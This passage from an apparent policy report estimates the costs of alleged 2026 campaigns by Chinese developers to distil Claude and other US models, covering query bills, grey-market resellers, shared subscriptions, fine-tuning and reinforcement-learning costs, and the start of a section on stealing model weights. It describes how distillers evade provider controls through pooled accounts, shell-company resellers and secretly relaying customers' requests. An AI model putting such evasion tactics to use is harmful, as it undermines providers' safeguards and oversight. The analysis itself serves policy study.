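| Alibaba | April 22–June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | $7.2–18 million |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | $38–94 million |
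| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 230–575 billion | $5.8–14 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | $3.0–7.6 million |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $0.9–2.1 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | $0.1–0.25 million |

The two Alibaba rows overlap, so adding them would count some queries twice. The June count covers 45 days, and the September count includes 36 of them. If Alibaba's queries were spread evenly over the 45 days, about 23 million of the June count's 28.8 million appear in both rows, and the total from April 22 to the end of July is about 157 million.

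The two counts are compatible. Subtracting 23 million from 151 million leaves 128 million exchanges for the 56 days after June 5, an average of 2.3 million a day, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Alibaba could therefore have reached the September total by speeding up, although Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic it had missed.

Even the largest bill in the table is small compared with the cost of independent training. At list price, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost at most 6% of the $142 million that Epoch AI attributes to its R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Alibaba's $94 million would be about 2% of the previous section's lowest estimate for the R&D compute behind a frontier model. Queries are also a less risky purchase than chips because, as Lambert points out, a large cluster requires a big financial commitment,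 while API customers pay as they go. They can also switch models quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### How far to trust the counts

All the counts in the table come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported US restrictions on selling them chips. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It says the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check these claims, so *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, treats the counts as allegations.

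The agencies' advisory supports the general charge but does not confirm the numbers. It names the five Chinese developers that Anthropic had accused by June or would accuse in September, and adds a sixth, StepFun. The agencies say the campaigns also targeted OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and have been running since at least late 2024.

China dismissed the advisory within a day (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance. The ministry did not address the allegations against individual companies, and the companies are not publicly known to have addressed them either (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

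The response to the June letter was similar. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology and said distillation was common across the industry. Alibaba had not answered their request for comment when they published. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime. None of these replies includes a competing count, so an analyst has only the accuser's figures.

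### Input tokens and caching

The $25 price applies to output, the text the model writes. Input, the text the customer sends, costs less, so pricing every token as output makes the estimated bill too high. The error is largest for coding, where each request may repeat the whole history of the task.

Suppose an exchange has 20,000 tokens, of which 18,000 are input at $5 per million and 2,000 are output at $25 per million. The input costs 9 cents and the output 5 cents, for a total of 14 cents. Pricing all 20,000 tokens as output gives 50 cents.

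Caching lowers the cost further. A provider can store text that it has already processed and charge much less when the customer sends the same text again. The full formula for one exchange is then:

cost per exchange = new input × input price + repeated input × cached price + output × output price

If 16,000 of an exchange's 18,000 input tokens repeat earlier text, and cached text costs $0.50 per million tokens, the repeated input costs 0.8 cents, the new input 1 cent and the output 5 cents. The total is 6.8 cents, less than a seventh of the 50 cents the exchange would cost if every token were priced as output. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would cost $14.4 million with every token priced as output, $4.0 million with input priced separately, and $2.0 million with caching as well.

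The split between input and output tokens depends on what the distiller wants. Anthropic says Alibaba's requests made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, which would increase the output. If half of the 20,000 tokens in each exchange were output and none of the input were cached, each exchange would cost 30 cents and Alibaba's June bill would be $8.6 million. Z.AI sent already collected text back through Claude to be cleaned. Cleaning needs about as much input as output, so an even split is a reasonable guess there too.

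### Flat-rate subscriptions

AI developers also sell subscriptions with a large monthly allowance for a fixed fee. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. How much they saved depends on how much output they got from each subscription before Anthropic closed the account.

At Lambert's lower figure of 10,000 tokens, an exchange costs 25 cents at the output price, so a $200 monthly plan becomes cheaper than paying per token after 800 exchanges. The February campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account. If every account had been on a $200 plan that lasted one month or less, the companies would have paid $4.8 million and saved nothing. Alibaba's June figures work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account, so the same plans would have saved it about 30%.

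Accounts that last longer can produce much bigger savings. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. At that rate, a $200 plan would pay for itself in a day, and 3,500 plans would supply 90 million exchanges in a month for $700,000, less than a cent each. Usage limits would probably stop most plans well short of that, and Anthropic does not say how many of the accounts were subscriptions. Estimating a campaign's costs therefore requires the number of accounts and their average life as well as the number of exchanges.

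### Why resold access is cheap

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer cannot open an account in its own name and pay the list price. Many instead use transfer stations, grey-market resellers that pass requests to US models through accounts outside China. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found that these resellers usually charge 1 yuan, or about 14 cents, for tokens with a list price of $1, and that discounts generally range from 70% to 90%.

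Transfer stations can charge so little partly because they pay little for access. They collect the $5 credits that Anthropic gives to new accounts, resell other customers' unused allowances, and use discounts meant for companies and universities. They also split $200 plans among several users. Some accounts come from people using stolen cards and cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how many.

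Free credits cannot have paid for much of a large campaign. The 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure would have received at most $120,000 in credit, about 3% of the lowest cost estimate based on Lambert's token counts. In a campaign of that size, most of any saving must come from subscriptions, discounts and stolen payment details. The price also has to cover the accounts that providers shut down. CNAS found that one transfer station, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

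Some transfer stations keep their prices low by answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, and the customer has no simple way to tell. Qian describes an audit of 17 resellers in which researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, found that this was widespread. What was sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 83.82% for Gemini 2.5 through Google's own API.

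Those scores limit how many of the answers could have been genuine. If the genuine answers were as good as Google's own and the substitutes were all wrong, then 37 ÷ 83.82, or 44%, of the answers came from Gemini 2.5. The substitutes surely got some questions right, so the genuine share was lower. A buyer paying 10% of list price for this mixture pays at least 23% of list price for each genuine answer, and still has to work out which answers are genuine. This was a bad case, and a large company could test a reseller before buying, but it shows that the real price can be higher than the advertised one.

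Resellers can also lose the benefit of caching, because they move customers between accounts to avoid detection and text cached under one account can't be used under another. In the example above, an exchange costs 14 cents at list price without caching, while a direct customer with caching would pay 6.8 cents. A reseller charging 10% of list would ask 1.4 cents, which is a saving of 79% on the direct customer's price, compared with an advertised 90%. At 30% of list, the reseller would ask 4.2 cents and the saving would be 38%, compared with an advertised 70%.

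The next table shows how these assumptions change the bill for Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, at 20,000 tokens each.

| Assumption | Cost per exchange | Total bill |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens at the output price | 50 cents | $14.4 million |
| 18,000 input and 2,000 output tokens | 14 cents | $4.0 million |
| The same, with 16,000 input tokens cached | 6.8 cents | $2.0 million |
| Reseller at 30% of list price, no caching | 4.2 cents | $1.2 million |
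| Reseller at 10% of list price, no caching | 1.4 cents | $0.4 million |

The highest bill is about 36 times the lowest for the same number of exchanges and tokens. Anthropic says the accused companies generally used resellers, so the lower rows are more realistic than the $25 price, and the list-price figures are best treated as a ceiling. A company buying hundreds of billions of tokens might pay less than a hobbyist if it negotiated a bulk discount, or more if it used up the cheap accounts.

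### When other people pay for the queries

Transfer stations may also make money by selling records of their customers' exchanges. Chinese developers told Qian that some operators make their real profit this way and use low prices to attract customers, but Qian could not verify this. Anthropic's September report has since described a case in which SenseTime trained on Claude exchanges it bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that recorded their users' traffic.

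A distiller that buys such records pays the vendor's price instead of paying for queries. Neither Qian nor Anthropic gives that price. The vendor can sell the same record to several developers, so it could charge each of them less than the original queries cost. However, the distiller gets answers to other people's questions and cannot choose its own.

The distiller's own customers may also pay for the queries. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If a company pays a reseller 1.4 cents for an exchange and charges its customer 2 cents, it makes 0.6 cents and gets the training data for free. It also saves the cost of running its own model for that request.

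According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect exchanges for training. If so, customers' fees would have covered part or all of the query bill. An estimate built from exchanges and prices gives the gross cost of the queries, so an analyst should subtract any such income before comparing distillation with another route.

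### What the counts include and leave out

Resellers serve many people who have nothing to do with distillation. Qian's examples include students, professors, hobbyists and software developers. She argues that Anthropic, in its February disclosure, and the White House, in its April memorandum, mistook a broad market for a tool of a few laboratories. Anthropic says that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If half of the 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax were unrelated to distillation, MiniMax's bill at the output price would fall to between $1.6 million and $4.1 million.

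CNAS writes that a model's provider cannot reliably tell the two apart by how the accounts behave, although it can still read the prompts. A shared set of accounts does not point to a single company either. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts that Alibaba used.

Even traffic that came from an accused company may not have been distillation. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems. Both uses may have helped the companies make better models, but they count as engineering costs. It is also unclear whether to count requests that a company relays for its customers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. At that rate, it would have relayed about 2.8 million between May and July, an eighth of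 the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it. Moonshot may have saved only some of the relayed exchanges for training.

Other errors make the counts too low. They include only the campaigns that a provider noticed and chose to disclose, and most of the published figures are for Claude alone. CNAS cites a Google report of more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign against Google's models, which would be 1 billion to 2.5 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically. Providers also have a limited view of how customers use their models through cloud companies. Amazon, for instance, promises its cloud customers not to share their requests or the answers with the model's developer.

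DeepSeek's figures show how unreliable a low count can be. Lambert thought the 150,000 exchanges disclosed in February were too few to have much effect on DeepSeek's next model. In July, Anthropic observed 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days. At that rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in little more than four hours. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its use of Claude in the meantime, or Anthropic may have missed most of the earlier traffic. The published data don't show which explanation is right, and the estimated query bill for the models DeepSeek released before July would be very different under each.

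SCSP's October report gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges by four companies, but its figures for the individual companies add up to 45.35 million. SCSP probably added Alibaba's 28.8 million to the "over 16 million" that Anthropic announced in February for the other three companies, whose individual figures sum to 16.55 million. The missing 550,000 exchanges would cost about $140,000 to $340,000 at the output price, so the discrepancy hardly matters. The omission of Anthropic's September report matters much more, because its count for Alibaba alone is more than three times SCSP's total.

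### Charging the bill to the right model

To find out what a particular model cost, an analyst also has to know which queries went into it. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out too late to be used for the original R1 or V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, which is also after the period the agencies give for the distillation, late 2024 to mid-2025.

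The agencies may be using "V3" for the whole family of models, including V3.2 from December 2025. The accusation could then be true, but only queries made before a version's training ended can count towards that version's cost.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away. Anyone can download it and run it on their own chips, so Moonshot would not have needed to pay OpenAI for queries. Any cost would appear in Moonshot's spending on computing, which the R&D ratios in the previous section already include.

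## Estimating what it costs to turn the answers into a working model

A distiller that has bought its answers must still pay for a base model, fine-tuning on the answers, reinforcement learning, filtering and skilled staff. Fine-tuning is the step most people think of as distillation, and it is usually the cheapest of the five.

### The fine-tuning bill

The formula for the cost of a training run also works for fine-tuning. Suppose the distiller has 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for the February campaigns, and a student model with 32 billion active weights. At six operations per weight per token, one pass through the data takes about 8 × 10^22 operations. On H800s at 30% utilisation, that is 72,000 chip-hours, or roughly $150,000 at $2 an hour. Using Epoch's ranges for utilisation and price, the cost is between $90,000 and $430,000.

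This works out at about 36 cents per million tokens for each pass of training. A million tokens of output costs $25 at Anthropic's list price, about 70 times as much. At the lowest reseller price in the previous section, 1.4 cents for an exchange of 20,000 tokens, a million tokens cost 70 cents, slightly less than two passes of training on them.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek made two to three passes over the data when it distilled R1 into smaller models. With that many passes, fine-tuning on 400 billion tokens would cost between $290,000 and $430,000. Even fine-tuning on everything Alibaba collected from May to July, at most 3.8 trillion tokens, would cost only about $1.4 million per pass. An analyst can get the fine-tuning cost wrong by a factor of three without changing the total much.

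Training on a small, well-chosen set of answers costs very little. Three passes through R1's 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $4,600 for the same student. That estimate makes the $450 that the Berkeley researchers spent on Sky-T1 less surprising. At $2 per chip-hour, $450 buys 225 chip-hours, enough to train a model with 32 billion weights on one pass through about 1.25 billion tokens.

### What R1's answers did for smaller models

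DeepSeek fine-tuned published models from Alibaba and Meta, each on the 800,000 examples it had made for R1. The table gives the scores Epoch AI collected for the students based on Alibaba's Qwen models, with the estimated cost of three passes over the examples at the prices above. AIME is a US school mathematics contest, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

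| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Fine-tuning bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | – |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | $4,600 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | $2,000 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | $1,000 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | $200 |

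The largest student reached 97% of R1's score on MATH, 91% on AIME and 87% on GPQA. The smallest reached 86% on MATH but only 36% on AIME and 47% on GPQA. A very small model can keep most of its teacher's ability in easier mathematics, but it loses much of the ability to solve hard problems and answer questions that need scientific knowledge. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the teacher's broad range of abilities.

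DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher. It scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the R1 project unfolded. If that run was as long as R1-Zero's, it cost around $175,000, or nearly 40 times the fine-tuning bill. For a small model with a good teacher available, distillation was cheaper and produced a better model. The comparison leaves out the cost of R1, which is fair for a rival that can use somebody else's teacher.

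DeepSeek describes fine-tuning these students on examples, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) confirms that they trained on plain text, although a note by Epoch states that they learned from R1's full probabilities. An API customer could therefore have used the same method, but closed models hide the reasoning that R1 displays. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without this reasoning would be very hard to train on, so DeepSeek's scores probably overstate what distilling Claude or GPT would achieve.

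### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

Three years ago the evidence pointed the other way. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

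On standard tests of factual questions, coding and general knowledge, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the crowd workers had missed their errors. Adding more imitation data hardly helped, whereas starting from a larger base model did. The researchers concluded that open developers should work on better base models.

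The team's one clear success in the same 2023 study was copying a narrow skill. When they trained a model on about 6,000 synthetic short factual questions about Wikipedia topics, with answers, its accuracy on that type of question rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's.

R1's fine-tuning set is nearly 30 times the largest that Gudibande and colleagues used, and the February campaigns may have collected a thousand times as much or more. Free base models are also now far stronger than the 13-billion-weight Llama of 2023. DeepSeek generated several worked solutions to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. It therefore trained its student models on full reasoning that led to right answers, whereas the 2023 models were trained on unchecked chat. But the warning about style still applies to anyone who judges a distilled model by how its answers read, and Epoch thinks such models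 are more likely to do well on a few chosen benchmarks than in general use.

### When a teacher beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study mostly by Apple researchers, asked when a teacher is worth using at all. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on as many as 512 billion tokens. Their measure was cross-entropy, which captures how badly a model predicts the next token of real text, so lower is better. In ordinary training it falls in a regular way as the number of weights N and the number of tokens D grow:

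L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the error that no model can remove, and the team estimated the other constants from its training runs. A longer formula that also includes the teacher's cross-entropy predicted the students' results to within about 1%.

For the same amount of computing, distillation produced a better student than ordinary training if the student's training budget was below a threshold and the teacher already existed or had other uses. Past that threshold, ordinary training caught up. The threshold rises with the student's size, so larger students benefit from a teacher over a wider range of budgets.

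The second condition follows from the arithmetic of who pays for what. In simplified form, with S for student and T for teacher:

operations ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term covers training the student, the second running the teacher over the student's data, and the third training the teacher. Suppose a student with 10 billion weights learns from 500 billion tokens, and its teacher has 100 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 3 × 10^22 operations, running the teacher takes 1 × 10^23, and training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10^24, forty times as many as training the student. A developer that had to do all three would do better to train the student normally. A distiller uses a teacher that its competitor has trained, and pays for running it through the API price.

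Busbridge and colleagues also found a capacity gap, meaning that beyond a certain point a stronger teacher produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it. Similarly, Lambert reports that open projects have had great trouble switching their fine-tuning recipes to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected. A distiller that pays extra for the newest frontier model may therefore gain little.

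Apple trained its student models on a teacher's full probabilities over ordinary web text, while an API customer buys written answers and uses them to teach a model particular skills. The general pattern Apple found should therefore apply to the API customer better than the exact thresholds do.

### The free base model

DeepSeek trained each of its distilled models from an existing model with downloadable weights. Open weights save a newcomer far more money than cheap queries do, because a base model like V3 would otherwise cost it perhaps $25 million to $58 million in R&D compute. Start-ups today have stronger models to choose from. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

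That saving comes from open weights rather than distillation, since a rival that never queries Claude can download the same file. The two are hard to separate completely, though. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has trained a model on what it extracted from an American one, others can freely distil from the result. A rival that starts from such a model benefits from queries that another company paid for.

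The supply of free base models also depends on companies that may stop releasing them. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, and that Meta has been moving away from open releases. Competitors can all use the same free models, so a large firm that wants to lead the market needs a better base model, and must then pay almost the full cost of independent training.

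### Reinforcement learning

DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3's base model into R1, which comes to $294,000 at $2 an hour. Of that, $202,000 went to training R1-Zero, the early version that used reinforcement learning alone, $10,000 to creating the fine-tuning data, and $82,000 to training R1 itself. The total excludes staff costs and the preliminary experiments DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips.

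These figures put the cost of a single attempt at a problem at roughly 3.8 cents, since R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or 5.3 million in all. The problems were mostly mathematics and programming exercises with answers that software could check. Developers now train models on long jobs, such as changing a large program without breaking it, and CNAS contrasts problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve with others that take 10 million.

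If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 10,000 tokens and the cost rises in proportion to length, an attempt of a million tokens would cost $3.80, and 5.3 million of them would cost $20 million. At 10 million tokens each, they would cost $200 million. A rival would make fewer attempts, but reinforcement learning for a model that can do long tasks clearly no longer costs just a few hundred thousand dollars.

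In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token, which gives the student far more guidance than a single reward at the end. Hugging Face cites a report by Alibaba's Qwen team in which this method took about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, which closed APIs don't provide, so the teacher has to be an open model or the developer's own.

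Most of the distillation in this year's technical reports is of this kind. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each subject and then merged them into one student. Z.AI used an earlier version of GLM-5 to restore skills the model had lost in later training stages, and Nvidia used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. An analyst who finds the word "distillation" in a Chinese report should check whose model was the teacher before counting it as evidence of copying.

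### Filtering, practice tasks and staff

A distiller discards many of the answers it pays for. DeepSeek threw out solutions that were wrong, mixed languages or were hard to read. If one bought answer in three passes such checks, each usable answer costs three times the price of a query. Checking mathematics costs almost nothing because software can compare the result with the known answer. For questions without a simple answer key, DeepSeek used V3 to judge the answers, and staff checked some of the written-out reasoning by hand.

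Good prompts may cost more to obtain than good answers. Lambert thinks prompts are often the hardest part to get, especially those that come with an environment, a practice setting where a model can attempt a task and software can check the result. Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, lists the variety of environments, their resistance to cheating and the reliability of their checks among the bottlenecks in reinforcement learning. Whatever a developer gets from a competitor's API, it still has to build these prompts and environments itself or buy them from specialists.

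In a small project, staff cost more than chips. Employing ten people at $200,000 a year each costs $1 million over six months, more than 200 times the cost of fine-tuning on a dataset the size of R1's. In a large project, staff probably cost 34% to 39% as much as R&D compute, based on the ratios from MiniMax and Z.AI.

The table combines these costs for two projects that each start from a downloaded model with around 32 billion active weights. The narrow project trains the model in mathematics or a similar skill, following R1's recipe. The broad project makes three training passes through 400 billion tokens, then runs the $20 million programme of million-token attempts. To cover experiments and failed runs, both estimates use the earlier finding that companies spend $3.40 to $9.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar they spend on final runs. Those ratios come from companies that train their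 own base models, so they are only a rough guide to projects that start from a downloaded one.

| Item | Narrow skill | Broad upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | free | free |
| Fine-tuning | $0.005 million | $0.4 million |
| Reinforcement learning | $0.3 million | $20 million |
| Experiments and failed runs | $1.0–2.8 million | $70–190 million |
| Staff | $1.0 million | $31–83 million |
| Total, without queries | $2.3–4.1 million | $120–295 million |

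The broad total is a little below the roughly $370 million that MiniMax spends in a year on everything except serving customers, which is about right for a company that skips pre-training. The February campaigns would have cost $4 million to $10 million at list price, less than a tenth of the broad total. Training a base model instead of downloading one would add tens of millions of dollars for a model of V3's size and billions for a frontier model.

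### How much computing distillation saves

These budgets show what a distiller spends, but not what it would have spent to reach the same level alone. Epoch AI tried to estimate that saving in April 2026. It first compared DeepSeek's Qwen students with models that had reached the same scores through more pre-training. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on the skill being tested, so Epoch looked for models that do well across many tests.

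One candidate was Olmo 3, an open model that the Allen Institute trained using distillation. Epoch writes that it outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. *Olmo 3* makes the more modest claim that the model comes close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and narrows the gap to the best. For two models of equal size, a sixth of the tokens means about a sixth of the pre-training operations. But the institute also selected its data carefully and did not train a version without distillation for comparison, so Epoch treats a factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

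The other candidate was OpenAI's "mini" models, which, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger one only about 56% of the time. The small models are worse at recalling facts, and an outsider should expect weaker results than OpenAI's because OpenAI has full access to its own teacher models.

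Epoch calls this evidence patchy, but guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and much more for a narrow skill. A three- to fivefold saving would reduce the $9.8 billion estimate for the R&D compute behind a frontier model to between $2.0 billion and $3.3 billion. This is a generous estimate of the saving, because it assumes distillation cuts the cost of experiments as much as the cost of final runs. Applying the same reduction to the $4.1 billion estimate could count part of the saving twice.

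A threefold saving lets a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power train as if it had three-tenths. It would still be behind, but close enough for an unusually good idea or a slow year at the leader to matter.

### The case that distillation matters most

The NSA, CISA and FBI make much stronger claims than Epoch. They say distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and that it significantly shortens development and lowers spending. Their evidence is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and they do not estimate how much any model improved.

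CNAS makes the fullest argument for a large effect. It reasons that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market are putting real effort into these campaigns, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns were not worthwhile. It cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. It also notes that China has few firms like Scale AI, which pays experts to write training data for American laboratories.

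The argument from effort is weaker than it looks, because queries cost so little compared with a company's other spending that even a modest improvement would justify them. A company's willingness to pay shows that the answers are worth more than they cost, which is consistent with both Epoch's several-fold saving and a much smaller one.

Interconnected, a blog whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories this year, agrees that China lacks a data industry but argues that a cut-off from distillation would be only a temporary setback, because such an industry is not hard to build. It describes distillation as a quick way to get data, which independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need more than laboratories inside large firms, since those can use their parent companies' data. That distinction now looks weaker, because Anthropic has since attributed by far the largest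 distillation campaign to Alibaba and a smaller one to Xiaomi, both of which Interconnected had placed among the firms with less need to distil.

### The case for reinforcement learning

Beren and Lambert, who both build models, think outsiders overrate distillation. Beren says distilled data gets a model started, and reinforcement learning then produces the large gains. Beren also says American companies distil from people, paying experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, while Chinese companies prefer to learn from models because it is vastly cheaper. Lambert adds that distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning accounted for more of a model's final performance at that time. He still thinks distillation is valuable when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

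R1 provides some evidence because DeepSeek published its scores after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples, the model already scored 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised that to 74.0%, a second round of fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples to 78.1%, and a final round of reinforcement learning to 79.8%. On ArenaHard, which tests how well a model handles ordinary users' requests, the final round raised the score from 75.6 to 92.3. Reinforcement learning supplied most of the gains after the first stage.

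Beren's best example is R1-Zero, which came within two points of R1's final AIME score without any fine-tuning. It shows that a developer can do without bought answers. It is not quite a test of what a model could do without help from others, because it started from V3's base model, which was trained on web pages that contained OpenAI's answers. DeepSeek's researchers also think reinforcement learning built on the many worked solutions in that training text. R1-Zero was a poor assistant despite its skill at maths, scoring only 53.6 on ArenaHard.

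### Kimi K3 and the fifteen days

The sharpest disagreement is over Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, and Kratsios had made a similar accusation in July. Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Lambert also thinks the dates mean Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers complained that the US government had produced no evidence.

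There was probably more time than Xia's joke suggests. Fable 5 existed by the middle of June, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using it, as NTD reported in *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, so somebody may have had access some weeks before July. Fine-tuning is also quick. A pass through 400 billion tokens, at 72,000 chip-hours, would take about 35 hours on 2,048 chips, and R1's training took roughly 80 hours on 512 chips. A larger student model would need more time or more chips, but Moonshot could have added a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers in two weeks.

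Two weeks is too short for Fable to have played a large role in the rest of the work. Moonshot must have finished K3's pre-training earlier, and Lambert describes fine-tuning as the start of a long process of filtering, further data generation and extensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September report gives another reason for doubt. It covers seven kinds of misuse, including distillation, but only one of its cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, so at most one of the campaigns it described can have used Fable.

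Even if K3 was not distilled from Fable, it may have been distilled from other models. The agencies list several earlier Claude models among Moonshot's teachers, and Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges between May and July to the company. Moonshot could have collected answers from those earlier models in time to train K3.

### An experiment that would settle it

The direct test, which CNAS describes, is to train the same frontier model with and without the distilled data. The two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. No outsider could get the developer's base model or gather the distilled answers, which are scattered across several American providers. The result might also soon be out of date, because companies keep finding new uses for a competitor's model.

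Comparing finished models is not enough to tell whether their makers copied skills. Chinese models are relatively strong in programming and science, which could mean that their makers copied the skills that are easiest to copy. CNAS observes that it could equally mean they spent limited computing power on the skills customers pay for.

A cheaper version would start from one open base model and repeat only the later stages. One copy would learn from a closed model's answers, and a second from its own correct answers to the same questions. A third would skip fine-tuning. All three would then get the same reinforcement learning, since a lead after fine-tuning might disappear during that stage. Running each copy three times, to allow for chance, would make nine runs. The experiment would cost under $3 million with R1's budget of about $0.3 million per run, or about $180 million with the $20 million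 programme for long tasks. A government institute could afford the smaller version, but that version would test the kind of model that companies built in early 2025, before they scaled up reinforcement learning.

Anthropic could make the experiment more realistic by fine-tuning an open model on the actual exchanges it attributed to Moonshot and Alibaba, since it presumably still holds the text of many of them. The agencies could answer much of the narrower question about K3 without training anything, by publishing how many exchanges with Fable they attribute to Moonshot and the dates of those exchanges.

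## Estimating the cost of stealing the weights

Stolen weights have no public price, unlike chips and API queries. Developers do not sell the weights of their best closed models, thieves do not disclose what they spent, and a successful theft may stay secret for years. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) cites an FBI figure of about $19 billion a year for what industrial espionage costs the US economy, but that figure measures victims' losses, and a thief may spend only a tiny fraction of what the victim loses.

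One way to estimate the cost is to add up the parts of an attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the example of an analyst who estimates that a serious flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or discover. RAND warns that this method is misleading when the attacker is a state, because states stockpile such tools and reuse them. RAND instead describes attackers by their people, time and money, and asks which defences each kind of attacker could overcome. The cost of stealing a lab's weights is then roughly the budget of the weakest attacker that its defences would probably not stop.

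### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

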